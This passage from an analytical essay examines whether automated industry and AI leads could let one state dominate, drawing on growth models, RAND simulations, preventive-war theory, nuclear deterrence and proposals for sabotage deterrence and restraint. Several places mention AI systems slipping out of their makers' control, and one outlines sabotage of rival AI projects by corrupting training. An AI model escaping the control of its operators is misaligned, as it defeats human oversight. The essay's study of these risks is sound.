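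This objection is strong for the early years, when AI needs existing factories, but it weakens as the leader builds its own. If a country started with a tenth of the world's industrial capital and doubled it every year, it would match the other nine tenths in a little over three years, assuming the other countries' capital didn't grow. But if their capital, such as Germany's robots, also doubled every year, the leader's share wouldn't rise.

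Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to prevent copying, and he is unsure whether anyone would make that effort.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion would need nearly nine doublings to overtake that. If its monopoly on the best AI lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. At one doubling a year, it would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, although he later raised his estimate of the chance because AI systems might improve a great deal before rivals caught up.

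### Whether copying would be too slow

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI sped up a country's technical progress a hundredfold, foreign engineers would still need months to obtain a new product, work out how it was made and set up production, and by then it would be obsolete. He adds that spying would become harder, because fewer humans would know anything worth stealing.

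Davidson answers that the copiers would also have AI. If AI can design a new robot a hundred times faster than people can, it should also be able to reverse-engineer one faster. Kokotajlo accepts this for countries with equally good AI, but expects the leader to have exclusive access to its best systems for at least several months, and to use that time to build an industry that no other country can catch up with.

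They therefore disagree mainly about how fast factories could multiply during those months. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as large as an equal rival if industry doubles every year, and 64 times as large if it doubles every month. Existing production methods support yearly doubling. Kokotajlo's scenario requires AI to develop, very early, manufacturing technology that nobody has demonstrated.

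Kokotajlo has also identified a mistake in his 2019 argument that a technological lead of between four months and three years might be enough for world domination during rapid progress. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he writes that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the world produces ten new ideas a year, a company with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If the world starts producing 100 a year and the company still has 30 secrets, its lead shrinks to about four months.

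A company can stay the same amount of time ahead only if its own discoveries speed up as much as everyone else's. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. He then adds a wind that pushes both cars, which represents public research. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. A country that relied heavily on foreign suppliers and published research would therefore lose some of its lead even if it kept its own discoveries secret.

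### Claiming resources in space

Davidson also argues that a country could outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate any economy confined to Earth. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system's resources, and its share of output would stay the same. To increase its share, it would need some advantage from arriving first.

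A country could still make its lead permanent by claiming resources. If it ran out of new technology to discover, it would stop pulling ahead, and other countries would eventually catch up. But if it had already taken 90% of the available energy, the others would have too little left to catch up.

In *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Davidson discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether this could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. Early arrivals in space could occupy scarce orbital slots and learn sooner how to build from materials already there, which would make launches from Earth less important.

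A near-monopoly on rockets would not amount to control of the solar system. Energy from space would matter most once industry on Earth ran short of land or began to overheat the planet, which would take most of a decade even if industry doubled every year. Rivals could use that time to build their own rockets, unless the leader stopped them.

### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a more detailed model to find out when a temporary lead in AGI would become a decisive economic advantage. It has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

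- technology, meaning how capable their AI systems are
- deployment, meaning how widely their economies use AI
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power available to run it
- other capital, such as factories.

The model measures gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. If *x*, *z* and *h* are the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and *y* is the gap in income per person, the gaps change each year at the rates

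*x*′ = *ax* + *β* min(*z*, *h*)

*z*′ = *bz* + *ρx* − *τ* max(*z* − *h*, 0)

*h*′ = *ch* + *μy*

During its head start, the leader also gets a temporary boost in all three.

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* describe how a lead changes on its own. If *a* is −0.14, a technology lead halves in five years as the follower copies the leader. If *a* is positive, the lead grows because better AI helps the leader develop still better AI. Sytsma treats this case as an intelligence explosion.

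The other terms connect the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (*β*), and better AI is worth using more widely (*ρ*). A richer bloc can buy more hardware (*μ*). A bloc that tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run is held back (*τ*).

Two further conditions give four cases: investors may respond quickly or slowly to higher productivity, and hardware may be plentiful or scarce.

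| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast investment | The lead grows if use and improvement reinforce each other faster than the follower copies | Scarcity slows the leader unless it spends its extra income on more hardware |
| Slow investment | The lead grows under the same condition, but the income gap opens later | Income, hardware, use and technology can reinforce one another after delays |

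With plentiful hardware, a lead can grow even when *a* and *b* are negative, if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. For example, if leads in technology and deployment would each fade at 20% a year on their own, *ab* is 0.04, so *β* and *ρ* need only be just above 0.2. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel.

When hardware is scarce and investment is fast, a lead grows only if *βμ* exceeds *a*(*c* + *μ*). If *a* and *c* are both −0.2 and *μ* is 0.05, *β* must exceed 0.6. Scarcity therefore makes it harder for a lead to grow. But a leader that passes this threshold benefits from scarcity, because it can afford the hardware its rival needs. Slow investment delays the income gap in either case but does not necessarily prevent it.

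Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the numbers at random from wide ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a technology lead (*a*) | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date; estimates of AI that automates AI research |
| Change in a deployment lead (*b*) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| Change in a hardware lead (*c*) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip plants and data centres |
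| Learning from use (*β*) | 0 to 1 | No data |
| Effect of better AI on use (*ρ*) | 0 to 1 | No data |
| Spending of extra income on hardware (*μ*) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Today's cloud spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| Strength of the hardware limit (*τ*) | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| Output of AI relative to a human worker | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and possibly greater efficiency |
| Yearly wear on other capital | 7% to 12% | National accounts |
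| Strength of each initial boost | 0 to 1 | No data |

The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Other capital received a fixed 30% of income.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma labels a run DEA-100 (for "decisive economic advantage") if the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. A leader that started out equal to the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that threshold. Just over half of the runs, 2,024 of 4,000, reached it.

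| Length of head start | Reached 100-fold gap, fast investment | Reached 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The follower caught up, or was on course to do so, in about 21% of runs. A longer head start made the gaps larger but hardly changed this share. In the remaining 28%, the gap was growing but had not reached a hundredfold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. "Decisive" seems too strong a word for these leads, since 20 years would be plenty of time for a change of policy or a new invention to reverse them.

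An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs. Reinvestment in scarce hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove only two. The flywheel is rare, even though its condition is easy to meet, because a bloc that deploys AI rapidly soon runs short of hardware.

These results depend heavily on the range for *a*. Every value from −0.30 to 0.50 is equally likely, so in about five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, a technology lead reinforces itself. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500, or about 5%. Someone sure that technology leads fade would therefore read the same simulations as evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely.

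The upper limit of 0.50 is also poorly supported. Sytsma takes an estimate that AI software now improves by about 1.4 log units a year and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of the extra progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of that half stays out of the follower's reach, so the technology gap widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies the 0.5 by the gap itself, so the gap widens faster as it grows. Starting from a gap of 0.25, ten years of steady widening would leave the leader about 190 times ahead. With the multiplication, and no other terms, the leader would be more than ten quadrillion times ahead. Sytsma accepts that constant relationships are only an approximation, and that if copying became easier as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a large but finite size.

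The percentages are therefore shares of the combinations of assumptions that lead to each result, not probabilities, and a different choice of ranges would change them. Sytsma found that modest changes to a few example scenarios almost never changed the outcome, but this doesn't test whether the ranges are sensible. The simulations are more useful for showing which quantities matter. The inequalities hold for any values, and show that a country could pull far ahead without an intelligence explosion if it learned enough from using AI and put enough of its income into hardware.

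The value of *a* would be hard to measure from public evidence. If Chinese AI models stay six months behind American ones while progress accelerates, the lead may look stable even though the gap in ability is growing, as with Kokotajlo's cars.

### What the RAND model assumes

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, including manual labour. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, although the gaps affect income less while human workers remain important. He also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, with no misuse or loss of control. A leader that lost control of its AI might end up with no advantage.

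The model has only two blocs, each producing a single good, and they do not trade goods. This leaves out much of Davidson's case against outgrowing the world, because the follower cannot earn money by hosting the leader's factories and no third country can sell to both sides. It also tracks income, not military power.

The model's treatment of hardware is a larger gap for manufacturing. Hardware in the model means the equipment that runs AI, while robots and factories count as other capital, which adjusts to income. The model therefore has no feedback loop in which robots build more robots or factories become cheaper with experience. Adding one could help the leader or a follower that began with more factories.

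### Acting early or late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by intervening once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries through technical standards and purchasing rules.

| Policy and strength | Prevented a 100-fold gap, intelligence explosion | Prevented a 100-fold gap, no intelligence explosion |
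|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion because it interrupts the loop between income and hardware, though the figures for those cases come from only about 80 runs. The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because they are weak. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.50. A policy that slowed the leader's AI research more sharply might do much better, if anyone could carry it out.

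Acting earlier helped most against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes when the follower began early, and far fewer when it waited. RAND says more generally in a summary that weak early action beats strong late action. The results support that claim less well for leads built on hardware, where strong denial worked almost equally well across the earlier starting points.

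In the simulations, a hundredfold gap typically took 14.5 years to open without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, though some runs with one took only three. Even if that gives the follower plenty of time, the model leaves out the follower's losses from denial and doesn't show how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would impose it. The bloc would probably need to control something the leader could not easily replace.

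### Which kind of state would lead

The country with the best AI would start first, but it might not have the most industry to build on. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States. If both stocks doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of nearly two and a half years to match China. Robot numbers are only a rough measure of industrial strength, and many existing robots might be of little use in a fully automated factory. Even so, an AI lead of a few months looks small compared with the head start required.

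RAND's summary points out that China could also gain an advantage by deploying AI widely and building infrastructure quickly, without ever having the best models. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) argues instead that a cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices prevents China from leading. This cycle is a serious problem for firms that depend on consumers. It would be less serious if the government bought the output, and a state that suddenly wanted more robots could use the idle factories.

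More output does not automatically mean better technology. In its podcast on the industrial explosion, Forethought raises the possibility that having twice a rival's GDP would be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. An advanced economy normally takes about 30 years to double, and its technology improves during that time. But a country that doubled its output in a year by building more of the same factories would have twice as many weapons of the same quality. It would gain 30 years of technological progress only if research had sped up as much as construction.

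The same podcast discusses whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage that could let them achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. One plausible reason is that they can hold down consumption. In Binder's central calculation, consumption cuts industrial growth from 0.59 a year to 0.32. A state that kept up the faster rate for five years would have nearly four times the output of a rival that started level with it and grew at the slower rate. An authoritarian government can also clear land and overrule local objections more easily.

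This argument has some historical support. The Soviet Union and China both grew rapidly for decades without secure private property rights (IMF, 2025). But Soviet growth later slowed badly, partly because planners struggled to know what to produce and factory managers had reasons to mislead them. AI might be better at working out what to produce, but it would still need honest information. Democracies can also divert output from consumption when they are frightened enough, as the United States did in the Second World War.

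Light regulation could help a state of any political type. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the notes to an interview with Binder, describes roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation, which suggests that a strictly regulated country could still compete. But small delays would add up. If two countries started with industries of equal size, and one doubled its industry every 12 months and the other every 15, the first country's industry would be four times as large after ten years. Competition would therefore press the slower country to relax its rules, including any that kept the machines safe.

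The leader in AI and the leader in industry could easily be different countries. The AI leader would then have to decide whether to sell its systems to the other's factories. Selling them would speed up a rival, but refusing would delay the rival only until it developed adequate AI of its own. If that took six months and industry doubled every year, the delay would leave the rival's industry smaller by a factor of 1.4.

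## Theories of arms races and preventive war

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Automated industry could create this situation unusually fast. A country whose output doubled in a year while its rival's stood still would gain as much ground as it would in 23 years of growing three percentage points faster. But the states most likely to compete this way have nuclear weapons, which make a preventive war far more dangerous to start and limit what a state could gain from an industrial lead.

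### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states in a dispute can almost always find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A state with an 80% chance of winning a territory could take roughly 80% of it by agreement, and both sides would avoid the losses of a war.

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that rational states miss such settlements for essentially two reasons. One is that each side knows things the other does not and has reasons to hide or misstate them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the forces in the region but could not use it to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims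 of strength and proof would have given away military secrets.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and its rival would like to accept, but no higher authority can enforce the promise. Fearon therefore blames preventive war on the lack of binding promises rather than on unequal growth itself. If he is right, an enforceable promise would remove the motive for preventive war without slowing anyone's growth.

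*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It treats the commitment problem as the greater danger.

### How large and fast a shift has to be

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. A rising state can try to keep the peace by making concessions, but it can concede only what it has now. If its rival stands to lose more than that from the shift, the rising state has to promise the rest for later, when it will have no reason to keep the promise.

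Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of it for good. The declining state has an even chance of winning now, and war would cost it the equivalent of 0.1 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9, which means that it values next year's income at nine tenths of this year's. An income of 1 a year for ever is then worth 10 in total, and fighting now is worth

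10 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4.0.

If the rival's chance of victory will rise to 0.8 next year, the declining state could then expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year from a war, so the rival would not have to offer it any more than that. Even if the rival concedes the whole prize this year, waiting is worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 1.9.

No concession can prevent this war. If the rival's chance of winning will rise only to 0.55, the declining state could still expect 0.35 a year from fighting later. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.35 = 4.15, so peace is possible, but only if the rival concedes at least 85% of the prize this year.

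With these numbers, the tipping point is a rise to about 0.57. Spreading a shift over time can also make it safe. If the rival's chance rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in five equal yearly steps, the two states could reach a deal at every step, though the rival would first have to concede 94% of the prize.

The same example can show roughly which industrial growth rates would be dangerous. Suppose a state and its rival start with equal industries, only the rival's grows, and each side's chance of victory equals its share of their combined output.

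| Doubling time of rival's industry | Rival's chance of victory after one year | Greatest value of waiting | Greatest value compared with fighting now (4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.51 | 4.5 | Higher: peace possible |
| 6 years | 0.53 | 4.3 | Higher: peace possible |
| 3 years | 0.56 | 4.1 | Higher: peace possible |
| 2 years | 0.59 | 3.8 | Lower: war |
| 1 year | 0.67 | 3.1 | Lower: war |

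Even very fast ordinary growth is on the safe side of the line, but Binder's central estimates are not. If the odds depended on the square of each side's output, similar to Lanchester's square law, a single doubling of the rival's output would raise its chance of winning to 0.8. If both countries' industries doubled every year, the odds would not change. The danger in this model comes from the difference between the two growth rates, so if all countries automated together, they could grow very fast without this danger.

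The shift in power would also be less abrupt if automation started small. If the rival's automated sector began at 1% of its industry and only that sector doubled each year, a deal would remain possible throughout, but in the eighth year the rival would have to concede about 98% of the prize. It is hard to imagine a government conceding that much just before it becomes dominant, so the model probably makes peace look easier than it would be.

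Powell also describes a route to war that needs no shift in power. Suppose the two states stay equally strong and share the prize evenly. Each gets 0.5 a year, worth 5.0 in total, which is better than the 4.0 from fighting. But if keeping up with the other's arms costs each state more than 0.1 a year, peace becomes worse than war, provided the winner could disarm. An industrial race could be this expensive even if neither side gained an advantage.

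One criticism of these theories is that they explain why wars start but not how they end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that fighting does not obviously solve a commitment problem unless one side destroys the other. If the loser survives, it can grow again, and the winner then has the same reason to attack. This is a serious reason to doubt that a short, limited strike would settle an industrial race.

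### What rivals would see, and what they could destroy

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than from ordinary economic growth. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack may deter it without a war. Secret investment is more dangerous because a state may hope to finish before anyone notices, and its rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

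Automated industry would combine the speed of a weapons programme with the visibility of a civilian economy. Satellites can photograph mines, power stations and factories, and a country could hardly double its electricity supply in secret. But a rival could not easily see how few people work inside the factories, how good the software is or how quickly the production lines could switch to weapons. Two governments might therefore agree on the size of an industry but disagree about the threat it posed. The threat of attack would also be a weaker deterrent, since a country would lose much more by giving up economic growth than by giving up a bomb programme.

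Leaders might be slow to believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experienced it, which makes preventive war less likely. Robot factories are easier to believe in, and their output would appear in trade and production figures. But the first few years might look like an ordinary investment boom. In the small-start case, the rival's chance of victory rises by less than two percentage points over the first three years and by more than eight in the eighth year alone. A government that waited for clear evidence would get it shortly before the most dangerous period.

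A state considering preventive war would also have to decide whether an attack could work. An industry that can rebuild itself is a difficult target. If it doubles every year and an attacker destroys three quarters of it, it recovers in two years, provided that the surviving factories can still make every part they need. They may well be unable to, since chip plants and large transformers take a long time to replace. The best time to attack would be early, when the automated sector was small and depended on a few sites, but leaders would then have the least reason to think an attack was necessary.

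Chip supply is a particular concern because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in one war game about a race to very advanced AI, the states that were falling behind regularly attacked the leader. Players do not lose real cities if they misjudge, so their choices are weak evidence about what governments would do.

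### The historical record

The best-known historical test is political scientist Graham Allison's study of 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. This fits the theory, but it cannot show that fear of decline caused the wars, since great powers have fought for many reasons. Other scholars also dispute which cases belong on the list.

Germany in 1914 is a clearer example. German leaders expected Russia's army and railways to become too strong for them within a few years, and some argued openly that it was better to fight soon. The political scientist Dale Copeland, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, treats this fear as a main cause of the First World War.

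Other large shifts in power passed without war. The United States overtook Britain as an industrial power in the late nineteenth century, and Britain gave way in a series of disputes in the Americas. The shift took decades, which is consistent with Powell's emphasis on speed.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they change the balance of power within a few years. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build a bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country. It had few bombs at first and no prospect of defeating the Soviet army without heavy losses, and its intelligence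 agencies expected the Soviet Union to take several years longer to build a bomb than it did.

States have been more willing to attack weaker opponents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied such cases between 1941 and 2000 and found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking another country's nuclear programme if they had fought that country before, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy diverged from their own. A shift in power therefore seems most likely to lead to an attack when hostility already exists and the target cannot retaliate strongly.

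The historical record suggests that preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely but gives little idea of how unlikely. No state has watched a rival's whole economy double in a year. In the closest cases, a new weapon made a country safe from invasion but did not enable it to conquer its opponents, so the opponents who held back were not risking their own survival. A government that feared a rival's industrial explosion might think that it would risk its survival by not attacking.

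### What nuclear weapons would prevent

Nuclear weapons reduce the danger of preventive war in two ways. First, they make fighting now much worse. If war in the worked example reduced the declining state's payoff by 0.5 a year instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth nothing and that state would always wait. Second, they limit what the declining state can lose later. A country with a hundred times its rival's output still could not safely invade if the rival could destroy several of the invader's largest cities in return.

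The protection that nuclear weapons provide is incomplete. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its opponents in everything short of nuclear war, and a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome their nuclear weapons as well. A state could plausibly achieve subnuclear dominance through industrial output alone. It might use overwhelming numbers of drones and ships to seize a disputed island or control a sea route, and its rival would have to decide whether stopping it was worth a nuclear war.

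Some writers think mass production could overcome nuclear weapons too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that highly automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He expects the resulting military advantage to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

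Building more interceptors would stop nearly every warhead only if interceptors fail independently of one another. Suppose a country faces 200 warheads and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the one it aims at. With two interceptors per warhead, an average of eight warheads (4%) get through. With four, the average falls to 0.3, and with six it falls to about 0.01, so the defender would not need thousands per warhead. But if the defender's sensors fail to track 2% of the warheads, perhaps because of decoys, four get through however many interceptors the defender has. The attacker could also blind the radars first or use weapons that do not follow a ballistic path, such as low-flying cruise missiles.

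Sensors may therefore matter more than interceptors. Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, and Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" among the breakthroughs that could undermine deterrence. If a cheap sensor could detect a submarine from 10 kilometres away, a little over a million of them would cover the world's oceans. Ukraine produces far more drones than that. But nobody has such a sensor, and countries could respond by making their submarines quieter, scattering decoys or destroying the sensors.

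Fearon doubts that any of these approaches would work. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in a 2025 essay for RAND that countermeasures could defeat them, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also stress how much would have to go right. A would-be conqueror must reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it can accept, and even one warhead hitting a modern city may be too much. The sceptics seem to have the better argument as long as the threatened state can keep updating its forces. Their argument is less convincing over a long period in which one side's industry and research grow much faster than the other's.

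A missile defence could be dangerous even if it did not work. If a rival began to build hundreds of thousands of interceptors, a nuclear state might fear that its weapons would soon be useless. This would recreate the commitment problem, and any preventive attack would have to come before the interceptors were ready. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union saw that missile defences could give either side an incentive to strike first, and restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

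### How attack and defence change as forces grow

If both sides automated, each would have far more weapons, and it is unclear whether this would help attackers or defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more in the same kind of capability. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growth helps the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large.

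Cyberattacks are the easiest illustration. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side searches for them independently, and the attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has not found and fixed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has about nine to use. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. At 90% the attacker has nine again, and at 99% about one. More searching helps the attacker at first because the defender still misses most flaws, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them.

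A small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader can go through the gaps, and a somewhat larger invading force can do more damage once through. When the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the invader has to fight its way across. The dense drone defences in Ukraine, where the front has barely moved, fit this pattern.

These results are somewhat reassuring about a world in which several states have automated industry. Cheap drones might favour attackers for a few years, then favour defenders once every town and base had its own interceptors. But the models are deliberately simple and apply only when both sides grow, so they do not cover a country whose industry grows while its neighbour's does not.

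Nuclear attack may also be an exception, because the number of weapons that get through matters more than the percentage. If both sides multiply their forces by ten and the defence still stops 96% of warheads, ten times as many will reach their targets. So the defender has to improve its interception rate as well as match the attacker's growth.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rival states can deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build a superintelligence that would give it a strategic monopoly, others will disable the project before it succeeds, so no state that knows this should try.

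Their proposed escalation ladder starts with spying, then moves to covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders to corrupt an AI system's training or hacking computers to degrade the results. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that defenders could not protect a large data centre, because no current system can stop hypersonic missiles aimed at one above ground, and building it underground would take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff from turning into war, they recommend that states explain their escalation ladders to each other, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

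The main objection is that the threat may not be believable. A state that bombs a nuclear power's data centres risks a nuclear reply, and it would have to act before knowing whether the project would succeed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". Cyberattacks are safer for the attacker, but experts disagree about whether they would be enough. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the risk of preventive war vary enormously, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

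Sabotage would be even harder to use against industrial growth. A bid for superintelligence might involve one very large computing project, but an industrial explosion would consist of thousands of factories, most of them making civilian goods. No single event would show that growth had become a bid for dominance. The computing that directs the robots might be a weak point. Binder calculates that data centres would make up only 0.5% of output in a fast-growing automated economy, so an attacker might stop a great deal of production by hitting a small part of the economy. The owner could reduce this risk by putting more of the computing inside the robots.

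### Agreeing not to race

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, but they argue that this is a reason not to race. A technology that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack first, and it would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country.

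They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma, each prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect. But the result depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident in its rival. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough. The argument therefore depends on whether a government expects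 victory to be worth more than a shared peace. A government that worried little about losing control of its AI might well expect that.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about its own survival would race. If the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will otherwise build one, building it first is the safer choice. They respond that an agreement could reduce the 20%.

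Katzke and Futerman's case for verification does not carry over well to factories. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need exceptionally large data centres that satellites can see. Automated industry would meet neither condition. The same plant could make delivery drones or attack drones, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell which might learn military secrets. A limit on finished weapons would be easier to check than a limit on factories, but a state that kept its factories could exceed it very quickly.

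Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They warn that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of the winner's AI. They also dispute that the race has begun. They argue that China is not obviously talking or acting as though it wants to reach superintelligence first, and that the belief that it is comes mainly from American companies and commentators. If the United States acts on this belief, it may start the race it fears.

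They recommend joint research on AI safety and, if that fails, sharing the results of American research anyway, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The evidence about China is weak because it comes mostly from what China says and does in public. China could have a secret programme and look much the same from outside, and it could change its policy quickly. The remedy, safe and reliable AI, also addresses only one of the three dangers. It would make an accident less likely, but each country could then automate its factories with more confidence and would still fear being overtaken.

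### Promising restraint

A leading state could instead try to solve the commitment problem directly. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained the power to do so. They call such a threat "trampling".

A state could not prove its peaceful intentions by making a large sacrifice in advance. An aggressive state would gladly make the same sacrifice to avoid a preventive war now and have the chance to dominate later. In the formal model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as great as the value of domination. Ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, are probably far too small. Intentions can also change. A rival might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change anyone.

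They therefore consider a range of measures, from the familiar to the very speculative:

| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | Leaders who broke their word would lose support at home and abroad | A dominant country might no longer care |
| Rules for AI systems | Developers would train AI to respect other countries' sovereignty | Training is unreliable, and the owner could reverse it |
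| Stronger powers for Congress | The president would have to consult Congress before a first strike | Covert or very short operations might escape the rules |
| Escrow | A third party would hold valuable assets and keep them if the United States broke its promise | The assets would have to be worth more than domination |
| Active shields | Weapons would fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors |
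| Automatic degradation | A first strike would disable the attacker's own key systems | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Under escrow, for example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

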